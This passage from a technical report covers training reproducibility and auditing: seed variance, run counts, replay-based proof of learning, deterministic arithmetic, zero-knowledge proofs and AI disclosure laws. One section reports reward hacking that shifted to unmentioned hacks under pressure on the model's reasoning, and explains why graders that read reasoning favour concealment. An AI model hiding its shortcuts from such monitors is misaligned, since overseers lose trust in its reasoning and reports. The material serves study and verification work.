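Fine-tuning results also vary with the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned several models with five seeds each. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case, so the direction of the effect was more reliable than its size.

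None of these studies varies only the parallel layout, or only the number format, and then measures refusals, reward hacking or emergent misalignment. Chang and colleagues changed hardware and software together, and only in pretraining. The claim that layout affects safety behaviour is therefore an inference from the changes in weighting and arithmetic described earlier.

### Training pressure on the written reasoning

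Training that acts on a model's written reasoning can change safety-relevant behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example, though hardware was not the cause. Google estimated the effect by analysing a small training run that was not part of any production model. The analysis looked at reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

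Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, so openly discussed shortcuts appeared to fall. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A simple calculation shows how pressure on the reasoning could do this. Suppose a successful hack earns a reward of 1, and a grader subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each hack it detects. It detects an openly described hack with probability $d_o$ and a silent one with probability $d_s$, so the expected reward is $1-\lambda d_o$ for an open hack and $1-\lambda d_s$ for a silent one. If the grader reads the reasoning, $d_s$ is lower than $d_o$, so training favours hacks that the reasoning does not mention. Training reduces hacking itself only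 if the penalty also makes the expected reward for silent hacks lower than for honest attempts.

If the features of the solutions track real hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common, while hacks that were mentioned at all fell by only about a tenth. Most of the 61% drop would then reflect less discussion of each hack. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the amount of discussion stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in discussion, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

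A paper that states only "we penalised reward hacking" leaves out whether the grader saw the model's reasoning. If one team shows its grader the reasoning and another hides it, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning less informative, even though both followed the published description.

### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare two training methods, researchers need enough complete runs of each to see past the random variation. For runs with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a true difference $\delta$, the usual estimate of the number of runs per method is

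$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With $\sigma=3$ points and $\delta=5$ points, $n$ is 5.6, so each method needs about six runs.

| Standard deviation | Difference to detect | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 10 points | 2 |
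| 3 points | 5 points | 6 |
| 3 points | 3 points | 16 |
| 6 points | 5 points | 23 |

Researchers also have to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs, which adds about one run to each figure.

Published spreads are in this range. *SafeEvo* (2026) compares training only the weights its method links to refusal with training the same number of randomly chosen weights. On Llama-3-8B, jailbreaks succeeded 5.48 ± 3.27% of the time with the method and 20.28 ± 6.00% with random weights. If those spreads are standard deviations over seeds, two or three runs of each are enough to detect a gap of that size. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 5.35 ± 2.44% and 12.58 ± 7.00%, and under the same assumption, detecting the gap would take about nine runs of each.

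Many safety effects are large enough to detect in a small study. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) trained with three seeds and reduced a measure of sensitivity to prompt templates from 23.80 ± 2.36 to 11.92 ± 1.04, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. *DACE* (2026) reports safety gains from adversarial training 10 to 100 times as large as the spread across three seeds. Across the same seeds, the differences between its method and a rival on harmless requests were noise. Most of its other tables come from single runs.

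More prompts cannot replace more runs. If $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between runs and $\sigma_p^2$ the variance from prompts and sampled answers, the variance of an average over $n$ runs with $m$ prompts each is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{nm}.$$

Increasing $m$ shrinks only the second term. Chang and colleagues collected more than 64,000 responses from each model, but the standard error with a single model was still 3.44 points. Using three pretraining runs reduced it to 1.99.

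Error bars often leave out variation between training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured emergent misalignment in eight models and 13 data sets with one training seed for each combination, and it acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates cover the evaluation data but not the full variation between training runs. *SHARD* (2026), which trains models to be both safe and helpful, did not have the resources to retrain every model with several seeds. It instead generated five sets of answers from fixed models, which it describes as no substitute for retraining. The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the scoring rule. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) used three seeds and found the same trends at every threshold for counting a response as misaligned, but the absolute rates differed.

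The missing experiment on parallel layout would be practical for fine-tuning. With a standard deviation of 3 points, six runs on each of two layouts would measure the difference to within about 4 points. At 43 steps per run, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the twelve runs would take a modest amount of compute for a small model.

### What a paper has to report

*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a paper on connecting time series with language, is a good model for reporting randomness. It reports that each process's random seed was 42 plus its rank in distributed training, and that saved random states were restored when reinforcement-learning runs resumed. It also discloses that each configuration was run once, that deterministic GPU code was not enforced, and that its confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

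For an alignment experiment to be repeatable, a paper also has to report the choices that can change the update:

| Part of training | What to report |
|---|---|
| Loss | The formula with its divisor; the group of examples over which the code averages; the loss mask; whether preference scores and KL penalties are sums or means |
| Batch | Global batch, micro-batch and accumulation steps; packing; handling of an incomplete last batch |
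| Layout | GPU model and the number of ranks for each type of parallelism; for mixture-of-experts models, the scope of load balancing and any capacity limit |
| Number formats | Formats of the weights, gradients, optimizer state and sampler; whether there is an fp32 master copy |
| Optimizer | Learning-rate schedule, number of steps and Adam's constants; the clipping threshold, and whether clipping comes before or after the ranks combine gradients |
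| Reinforcement learning | Reward code and the text that each grader sees; sampler software; source of the old probabilities; any mismatch correction; how often the sampler gets new weights |
| Randomness | Seeds and how each rank derives its own; use of deterministic kernels; the number of complete training runs behind each result |
| Evaluation | Prompts, judge and threshold; whether error bars cover training runs, prompts or sampled answers |

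Released code specifies much of what this table lists, but only if the exact software versions are given too. The 2024 fix to Hugging Face's Transformers library changed the weight of each token in the loss, so an unedited training script can train on a different objective after an update.

Papers could also publish the loss and gradient norm for one specified batch at the starting weights. A second team could compute both numbers before training with a single forward and backward pass. A mismatch larger than rounding error would reveal a wrong divisor or loss mask.

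## Checking a training run by repeating it

A second team can test its own code against a published loss and gradient norm, but these values do not show that the developer used that code to train the released model. An outsider can check this by repeating part of the training and comparing the result with the developer's records.

### Sealing the records before the check

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, set out the basic idea. A developer keeps the intermediate weights and the order of the data, and a checker recomputes some of the steps. In its current form, the protocol goes as follows:

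1. Before training, the developer fixes the data, code, settings and random seeds.
2. During training, the program saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. After training, the developer publishes a hash of all these records, so that any later change to them would show.
4. The checker then picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two checkpoints.
5. For each segment, the checker loads the first checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the resulting weights with the second checkpoint.

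The developer has to publish the hash before the checker chooses, because otherwise only the chosen segments would need to be genuine.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing companies that fine-tune models for clients, saves checkpoints that contain the weights, Adam's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, even an honest replay can diverge from the original run.

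Repeating a reinforcement learning run requires still more records, because the model writes its own training text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what a team must record to repeat a sampler's output exactly, including the number of GPUs and how the model is split across them, the number formats, the state of the cache and the other requests in each batch. Even a complete record does not guarantee an exact match. A team could instead save the sampled text and repeat only the trainer's part, but then the check would not show that the text came from the model.

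### How many segments to check

If a developer has altered $m$ of $n$ segments and the checker repeats $k$ of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered segment is

$$P=1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For a single altered segment this is simply $k/n$. With 200 segments the chances are:

| Segments altered | 10 checked | 50 checked | 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
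| 5 | 23% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 41% | 95% | 99.9% |

One altered segment changes all the weights that follow, but later segments still pass the check, because the program computed them correctly from the altered weights. Random checks are therefore likely to catch widespread changes but could easily miss a single one. This gap is serious because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few training examples can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

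To find altered steps with fewer checks, Xia and colleagues rank steps by how unusual their recorded loss changes and update sizes are, then draw most checks from the top 15%. They tested this on 200-step fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, with five altered steps in each run. When the alteration was a fourfold learning rate, the top 15% contained three of the five altered steps in every run, and 19 checks gave a 90% chance of selecting at least one, compared with 74 under uniform sampling. When the alteration was a skipped update, the top 15% contained none of the altered steps in two runs and one in the third. Those two runs needed 92 checks for the same chance. Calculating these numbers requires knowing which steps were altered, so they show what is possible, but a real audit could not promise the same results.

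Replay can also take longer than the number of checks suggests, because each check has to start from the nearest earlier checkpoint. In one test on a 100-step run, Xia and colleagues' checker drew ten steps and stopped at the eighth of them, where the recorded update size was false. By then it had replayed 34 steps and taken 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the whole training run.

### Why a tolerance leaves room for drift

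Comparing weights is easy if an honest replay matches the original bit for bit. A replay on a different type of GPU usually doesn't, because the hardware groups sums differently. The checker must then either accept small differences or eliminate them.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that depends on how far the weights moved. If a segment goes from $W_{i-1}$ to $W_i$ and the replay ends at $\hat W_i$, the segment passes when

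$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i-W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert \hat W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert\big)}<\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two results may differ by 1% of the distance that the weights moved in that segment.

A tolerance can catch large changes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) compared pairs of trained models. The weights were 1.1 apart on average when only the type of GPU changed, and 133 apart when the order of the data changed. A tolerance between these values would easily separate the two cases.

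Small changes are harder, because each replay starts again from the developer's own checkpoint. The checker sees the difference that arises in one segment and never the total. Suppose every segment differs from an exact replay by a distance $d$, just inside the tolerance. As with errors over many training steps, differences in unrelated directions mostly cancel, while a steady bias adds up:

$$\text{independent errors: } d\sqrt n,\qquad \text{steady bias: } d\,n.$$

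Over 10,000 segments, a steady bias moves the weights 100 times as far as independent errors of the same size.

A tolerance that looks strict for one segment may still allow a large difference over a whole run. Suppose the weights move a distance $D$ in each segment, and these movements point in unrelated directions. After 10,000 segments, the model is about $100D$ from where it started. A bias of 1% of $D$ per segment, always in the same direction, also adds up to $100D$, so it could move the model as far as the whole of training did. In a real run, the movements partly line up, which makes the bias a smaller share of the total, and later training can shrink or enlarge any difference.

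Tightening the tolerance helps only until it reaches the size of ordinary rounding differences. With a tighter tolerance, the checker would reject honest developers. A checker could also test whether the differences from several segments share a direction, but a shared direction would not prove dishonesty, since rounding errors can also be biased in one direction, as they were in flash attention.

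Early proof-of-learning schemes relied on tolerances and turned out to be forgeable. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making such schemes robust and scalable among the field's unsolved problems.

### Sharing rounding decisions between GPU types

Srivastava and colleagues avoid needing a tolerance by making different GPUs produce identical weights. In their setting, a client pays a company to train a model and can ask an auditor to repeat the run. The company trains in 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's results to 32 bits in both the forward and backward passes. Each gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers contains about 537 million 64-bit steps, so a difference in the last few bits of a 64-bit result nearly always disappears in the rounding.

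Rounding occasionally fails to remove the difference between two GPUs' results. For example, if the target format could hold only whole numbers, and the company's GPU computed 2.4999 while the auditor's computed 2.5001, the first would round to 2 and the second to 3. The two runs would then diverge. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests, rounding alone did not prevent this divergence.

They therefore have the company record which way it rounded, so that the auditor can round the same way. In the example, the company records "down" and the auditor rounds 2.5001 to 2.

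But the auditor must not copy every decision. Suppose the company's GPU computes 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, while the auditor's computes 2.9999. The auditor would round up to 3 on its own, but copying the company's decision to round down would give 2. The company therefore records a direction only if its value is further than some threshold from the number it rounds to, and otherwise records "ignore". With a threshold of 0.25 in this example, the two results agree whenever the GPUs' values differ by less than 0.25. Srivastava and colleagues tune the threshold for each kind of layer, because convolutions differ more between GPUs than normalization layers do.

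Srivastava and colleagues had to handle random numbers separately, because PyTorch's generator gave different numbers on different GPUs from the same seed once a request was large enough. When a request exceeded 40,960 numbers, one older GPU gave different numbers from the rest. The team solved this by making several smaller requests and joining the results.

They tested the method on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on Shakespeare. For every pair of GPU types, the auditor's weights matched the company's exactly.

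| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log, one byte per decision | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log, packed and compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Log, packed and compressed, with coarser rounding | 91 MB | 18 MB |
| Decisions the auditor had to correct | about 25 | about 21 |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time for the company | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |

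The company takes 1.2 to 1.4 times the original time, and the auditor takes 1.3 to 1.7 times. These ratios may understate the full slowdown. The baseline omits the rounding and logging but may still use 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower than 32-bit on many GPUs.

Storage is the larger obstacle. Each step adds tens or hundreds of millions of entries to the log, one for every number a layer produces, but the auditor needs only a couple of dozen of them. If every step needs as much space as the one in the table, the 100-epoch ResNet-50 run produces about 7 TB of logs. A GPT-2 step covers 512 tokens, so its log takes about 35 kB per token. At that rate, training on 400 billion tokens would produce about 14,000 TB of logs, and a larger model would need more space per token.

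When the auditor's result differs from the company's, they need to find where the two runs diverged. Each party arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a tree, in which every node is the hash of the two below it. If the hashes at the top differ, they compare the next level down and follow the first branch that differs, continuing until they reach a single checkpoint. With 16,384 checkpoints, this takes 14 comparisons. A judge then repeats only the disputed interval to decide who is right. This settles the dispute with little computation by the judge, but the auditor still has to repeat the entire run.

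Srivastava and colleagues tested only single-GPU runs and left distributed training to later work. They also did not resolve what a dishonest company could achieve by falsifying the log.

### Fixed-order arithmetic at larger scale

Later systems don't need the log because they make every machine add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn. For a matrix multiplication, the GPU still computes many outputs in parallel, but it adds the terms of each output in a fixed order.

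Verde uses this to settle disputes between two or more providers that train the same model. A referee first compares their checkpoint hashes to find the training step where they diverge. The referee then finds the first operation in that step whose results differ, and recomputes only that operation. To narrow down the step, the providers must repeat some training with more frequent checkpoints. If they save 20 checkpoints at each stage, they repeat less than 6% of the run.

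The result is correct if at least one provider is honest. The client pays for at least two complete runs, and each is slower than normal. On an A100 GPU, RepOps added 67% to the training time of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 126% to the LoRA fine-tuning time of an 8-billion-parameter one. On an older T4, it added 374% to the smaller model's training time. This version worked only in fp32 and on one GPU per provider.

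OPEN-1B, a training run that Donaghy and colleagues reported in September 2026, extended the approach to a cluster. Gensyn trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs, and published a hash of the state after every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single NVIDIA GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer and should get the same bits.

Getting identical results on different hardware took more than a fixed order of addition. Some chips multiply and add in one instruction that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the library does the same on all hardware. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the training data does not depend on the number of GPUs. The cluster also combines its gradients in an order that a single machine can follow one rank at a time. Failures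 and other engineering problems split the run into seven parts, and the engineers repeated some steps after each restart, which gave them more chances to compare hashes.

Training took 27.8 days. It would have taken about four days at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for ordinary PyTorch on the same cluster. Computing the hashes took about 6 seconds of each step, which typically lasted 28 seconds. To save time, they used 8-bit integers for most of the matrix multiplications, and by the end the loss differed by about 0.2 from that of an ordinary bf16 run.

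Auditing the whole run would also take a single H100 about three years, at roughly 20 minutes for each of the 80,957 steps. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps. If they pick steps at random without coordinating, they will need about 960,000 checks on average to cover every step. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so checking the last step before a checkpoint means first replaying the 99 steps before it, which takes more than a day.

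Auditors who use the same type of GPU and the same software as the developer can avoid most of this slowdown. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 LoRA fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. Recording a replayable run slowed training by 13–50% at 7 billion parameters, with the larger slowdowns on longer texts. Deterministic kernels caused nearly all of the slowdown, and the hashes and checkpoints added less than 1%.

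A third option is to let the developer train at full speed and have the checker imitate the GPU. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) used test inputs to work out how NVIDIA's matrix units round and in what order they add. It could then reproduce the matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU, for three generations of GPU and for fp16, bf16 and fp8. This removes an important obstacle to checking on different hardware. However, a complete replay also has to reproduce all the other operations and the communication between GPUs, and replaying the training of a large model on a CPU would take a long time.

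### Cheaper tests and cryptographic proofs

Repeating a training run takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues look for signs of the claimed data in the checkpoints. A model's loss is unusually low on text it has just been trained on, compared with similar text it has not been trained on. This difference is largest at the checkpoint right after the text and then fades. A checker can therefore test whether each checkpoint reflects the data that the developer says came before it, using only forward passes on a small sample.

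The developer also computes the random seed from a hash of the whole data set, so changing a single example changes both the starting weights and the order of all the data.

Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The checker repeats only the segments that look suspicious. Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they trained themselves and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker late in training, when the learning rate is low. The test estimates how much of the claimed data the developer left out, but it can miss a small amount of undisclosed data. The protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist in advance.

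A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or the data. The developer's program turns each operation into equations over whole numbers and produces a short proof that they all hold. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce. Arun and colleagues estimate that general proof systems take 10,000 or more times as much work as the computation itself.

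*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes an early system for proving the training of simple models such as logistic regression. For neural networks, published proving times vary widely. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes far longer for VGG-11, an image classifier of similar size according to Srivastava and colleagues. They report 22 minutes per update, while Liang, Guo and colleagues report about 15 in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). At 15 minutes each, proving 100,000 updates one after another would take almost three years. The gap between zkDL and Kaizen is partly due to the networks they were tested on, since an image classifier like VGG-11 applies each weight at many positions in an image.

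For language models, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) limits the proof to LoRA's small added matrices. It reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the size of those matrices, and a final proof of about 4 MB that a laptop can check in 0.2 seconds.

Liang and colleagues prove a result of training rather than the training process itself. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the model has on it. The computation required no longer depends on the length of training. For the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof took 131 seconds. It applies to a copy of the weights converted to integers, so the proven loss can differ slightly from that of the model users receive. The proof does not show how the developer trained the model.

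| Method | What the checker does | Largest model with a reported cost | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Repeats chosen segments, with a tolerance | 117M (GPT-2) | 2.78 GB of saved weights per step, by Srivastava and colleagues' estimate |
| Proof-of-training-data | Tests for traces of the data, and repeats suspicious segments | 1B (Pythia) | 1.3% of training compute, plus any repeated segments |
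| Rounding logs | Repeats the whole run exactly | 117M (GPT-2) | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus 18 MB per step |
| Verde | Recomputes one disputed operation | 8B, LoRA only | At least two runs, each 2.3 times as long |
| OPEN-1B | Repeats any step exactly | 1.61B, full pretraining | About 5 times the training time, before hashing |
| ReplayAudit | Repeats chosen segments exactly | 7B, LoRA only | 13–50% more training time |
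| Zero-knowledge proof of full updates | Checks a short proof | About 10M | From under 1 second to 22 minutes per update |

The methods' overheads are not directly comparable, because some methods repeat the whole run and others check only a sample of it. But exact replay has scaled to much larger models than proofs of full training have, though even the largest models in the table are small by current standards.

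### Correct execution of the wrong objective

An exact replay supports the claim that a particular program produced these weights, but it does not show that the program optimizes the stated objective. If the code divides by the wrong number of tokens, the replay repeats the error and still produces weights that match the original bit for bit.

OPEN-1B's replay procedure divides each micro-batch's loss by the number of accumulation steps, adds up the gradients on each rank, and then averages over the ranks. If each loss is a mean over tokens, this is the local averaging described earlier. It still weights tokens equally in OPEN-1B, because every sequence has 4,096 tokens to predict. If a developer used the same procedure on conversations of different lengths, an auditor who replayed the run would reproduce the uneven token weights exactly and find nothing wrong.

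An exact replay must group examples as the original cluster did, because a different grouping would change the last bits of the results. It therefore repeats any effect the grouping had on the objective, so a checker cannot detect that effect by comparing the two runs. Computing the gradient over the whole batch at once could expose the problem, but the results would no longer match the original run exactly.

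Donaghy and colleagues found a more serious fault in an earlier attempt at their run. After about 116 billion tokens, the gradient slowly began to grow. They traced this to their 8-bit attention code, which returned a gradient of zero for the queries, so the loss had no influence on the query weights. A replay with the same code would have returned the same zeros. They found the fault by monitoring the size of the gradient and fixed it before the released run.

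The released run may also have lost updates to rounding. It stores its weights in bf16 without an fp32 master copy and rounds them to the nearest bf16 value after every step. By the end of training, the learning rate was 0.000045, and the run's Adam settings limited each step to about 0.000052. A weight of 0.02 changes only if the step exceeds about 0.000061, so weights of that size or larger were stuck for the last part of training. A matching hash would not reveal these lost updates, and it is unclear how much they mattered. The published recipe states the format, so the run does match its description.

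The other methods also can't detect a mistake in the training program itself. Two honest providers who run the same faulty program get the same result, so Verde's referee has no dispute to settle. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the developer followed the equations, including any mistake in them.

Testing the objective is a separate task that takes much less compute. The reference tests described earlier compare the gradient from one training step with an independent calculation, but they do not show that the developer used the tested code to train the released model. A checker with access to the sealed records can combine a reference test with a replay. The checker loads a checkpoint, repeats the next step exactly, and uses separate code to compute the gradient of the stated loss on the same batch. The replayed weights should match the developer's records bit for bit. The two gradients,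 taken before clipping and the optimizer, should agree to within rounding error. Allowing a tolerance is less of a problem here, because a wrong divisor or a missing gradient usually causes a much larger difference than rounding does. A small bias in the rounding itself could still go unnoticed.

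## What developers must disclose about training and what an auditor can conclude

To combine a replay with a reference test, an auditor needs the developer's code, data order and checkpoints. The main laws on advanced AI models do not require developers to hand these over routinely. They require written descriptions instead, and only some of these laws let an outsider check the descriptions against the company's records.

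### What the European Union requires

*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep. This includes the training methods, the key design choices and their rationale, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Providers must also describe their data and state how much computation they used. If a model poses a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole, the provider must also describe its evaluations, adversarial tests and alignment training. The annex does not mention training code, logs or replay.

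The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) turns this list into a form. The entry on training should be a general description of about 400 words. The sample answer describes a model trained to predict the next word with a cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimizer, and then trained for 10 epochs on human preferences. A developer could truthfully submit that answer whether its code weights every token equally or gives extra weight to tokens in small micro-batches.

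Regulators see the form only if they ask for it, and companies that build on the model do not receive the entry on training. Signatories keep each version until ten years after the model's release. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that the code also commits them to describing how the model should behave, including which principles it should follow and which topics it should refuse. A developer could use many different training objectives to pursue the behavior described.

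*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient. The office can appoint independent experts and request source code. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, these powers begin on 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine for noncompliance is 3% of global annual turnover.

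*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists the kinds of access that the European Commission may request, including source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The list does not name training logs, configurations or checkpoints, but it is not exhaustive, so the Commission could probably request them. A provider might argue that records of a finished run are not part of the model. It may also have deleted them, since the code of practice's ten-year retention rule covers only the documentation.

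### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states regulate the developers of the largest models, and they put most of the duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its core provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each new model. The report covers matters such as the release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but not the training objective. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law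 for lacking a systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires nearly the same reports as California's and does not require an audit. The state's financial regulator may still ask for more. It has broad authority to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement containing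 whatever information the regulator requires, although the statute itself lists names, addresses, owners and contacts.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes furthest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer may instead follow federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, but those rules must also require independent audits.

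The Illinois audit covers the developer's risk framework and its published reports, neither of which has to describe the training objective. But the same section of the law bans materially false statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. If a developer promises in its framework never to train on the model's written reasoning, because doing so could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, the auditor could reasonably ask for training records to check the promise. A developer that makes no such promise gives the auditor no reason to ask, so the law may discourage specific statements about training.

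| Law | Required statement about the objective | Outside check | Access to training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general description | Evaluation by the Commission or its experts | On request |
| California SB 53 | None | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | None | None in the statute, but the regulator can make rules | None in the statute |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Annual audit from 2028 | If the audit reasonably needs it |

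None of the four laws requires a developer to make its training runs repeatable.

### What outside evaluators can see

All three state laws require a large developer's transparency report to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, but do not require it to state which records the evaluators saw.

The independent experts whom the European Commission appoints may see much more. Under the Commission's regulation, providers must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contract between the expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months. An organisation that already evaluates models for a developer may therefore struggle to qualify.

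When a developer voluntarily invites an evaluator, the evaluator sees only what the two have agreed on, which may not include the code, configuration and logs of a particular training run. Readers therefore need to know which records the evaluator examined. Illinois will require its auditors' reports to describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed.

### Which evidence each claim needs

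Developers make several kinds of claim about training, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We trained on these data" | A sealed list of the data, and tests for traces of them in the checkpoints | A small amount of undisclosed data |
| "We used this much compute" | Chip-days, parameter and token counts, power records | Runs that the developer left out |
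| "This is the loss we wrote" | Source code and configuration | The program may compute something else |
| "This is the loss the program computed" | An independent gradient calculation on a replayed step | Steps that nobody checked, and small biases in rounding |
| "We added no other term" | Complete records from the first weights to the released ones | Anything missing from those records |

Compute is the easiest claim to check, because several figures have to agree. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* asks for the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, the total computation $C$ and the time in days of use per type of chip. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token,

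$$C\approx 6ND,$$

because the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and token, and the backward pass about four. With 73 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, $C$ is about $6.6\times10^{24}$. An H100 GPU can perform at most about $8.5\times10^{19}$ bf16 operations a day, and large runs often reach around 40% of that, so this run would take about 190,000 GPU-days. Even at full speed it would take 77,000. If the developer reported 50,000, it either used a faster format such as fp8 or made a mistake.

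All of these figures stay the same if the code divides the loss by the wrong number of tokens. To check the loss, an auditor needs the code and a gradient calculation.

It is harder to show that a developer added no other term. Suppose the code follows $\nabla L+\lambda\nabla P$, where $P$ is an undisclosed penalty and $\lambda$ its coefficient. If rounding changes the gradient by 5% of its length and the penalty contributes a steady 1%, a comparison on one batch will miss the penalty. An auditor could average the difference between the developer's gradient and one computed independently over 400 batches at the same checkpoint. Rounding errors that are independent across batches would shrink to 0.25%, and the penalty would be detectable. But rounding that is biased in one direction would look the same as a penalty.

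In reinforcement learning, an extra term in the objective usually enters through the reward. The code then computes the correct gradient for that reward, so a gradient test that uses the recorded rewards cannot detect the term. The auditor has to examine how the program produced those rewards.

### Testing a claim about written reasoning

Consider the claim "we did not train on the model's written reasoning". Let a response consist of reasoning $z$ followed by an answer $a$. In the notation used earlier, with $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, the policy gradient is

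$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[A\Big(\sum_{t\in z}\nabla\log p(y_t)+\sum_{t\in a}\nabla\log p(y_t)\Big)\Big].$$

The first sum changes the reasoning even if the reward depends only on the answer, so the claim, read literally, is false for any model trained this way. The developer probably means that the content of the reasoning never affected the reward, so that $R(z,a)=R(z',a)$ for any two pieces of reasoning $z$ and $z'$.

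An auditor can test this narrower claim by taking recorded responses, replacing the reasoning in each with reasoning from another response, and rerunning the grader on the same answers. If the scores change more than they do when the grader scores the same text twice, the reward depends on the reasoning.

Passing this test does not rule out other kinds of pressure. A length penalty that counts reasoning tokens rewards shorter reasoning, and a KL penalty may cover those tokens too. The developer may also have fine-tuned the model on reasoning that an earlier model wrote and a grader selected. A developer making a precise claim would state whether it covers these cases.

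| Record | Would support the claim | Would refute or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Grader code and instructions for every task | The code removes the reasoning before grading | The grader receives the whole response |
| Logged grader inputs | No input contains reasoning | Some inputs contain reasoning |
| Run configurations | No length or KL penalty covers reasoning tokens | Such a penalty has a coefficient above zero |
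| Fine-tuning data and loss masks | The loss excludes all reasoning | Some reasoning counts toward the loss |
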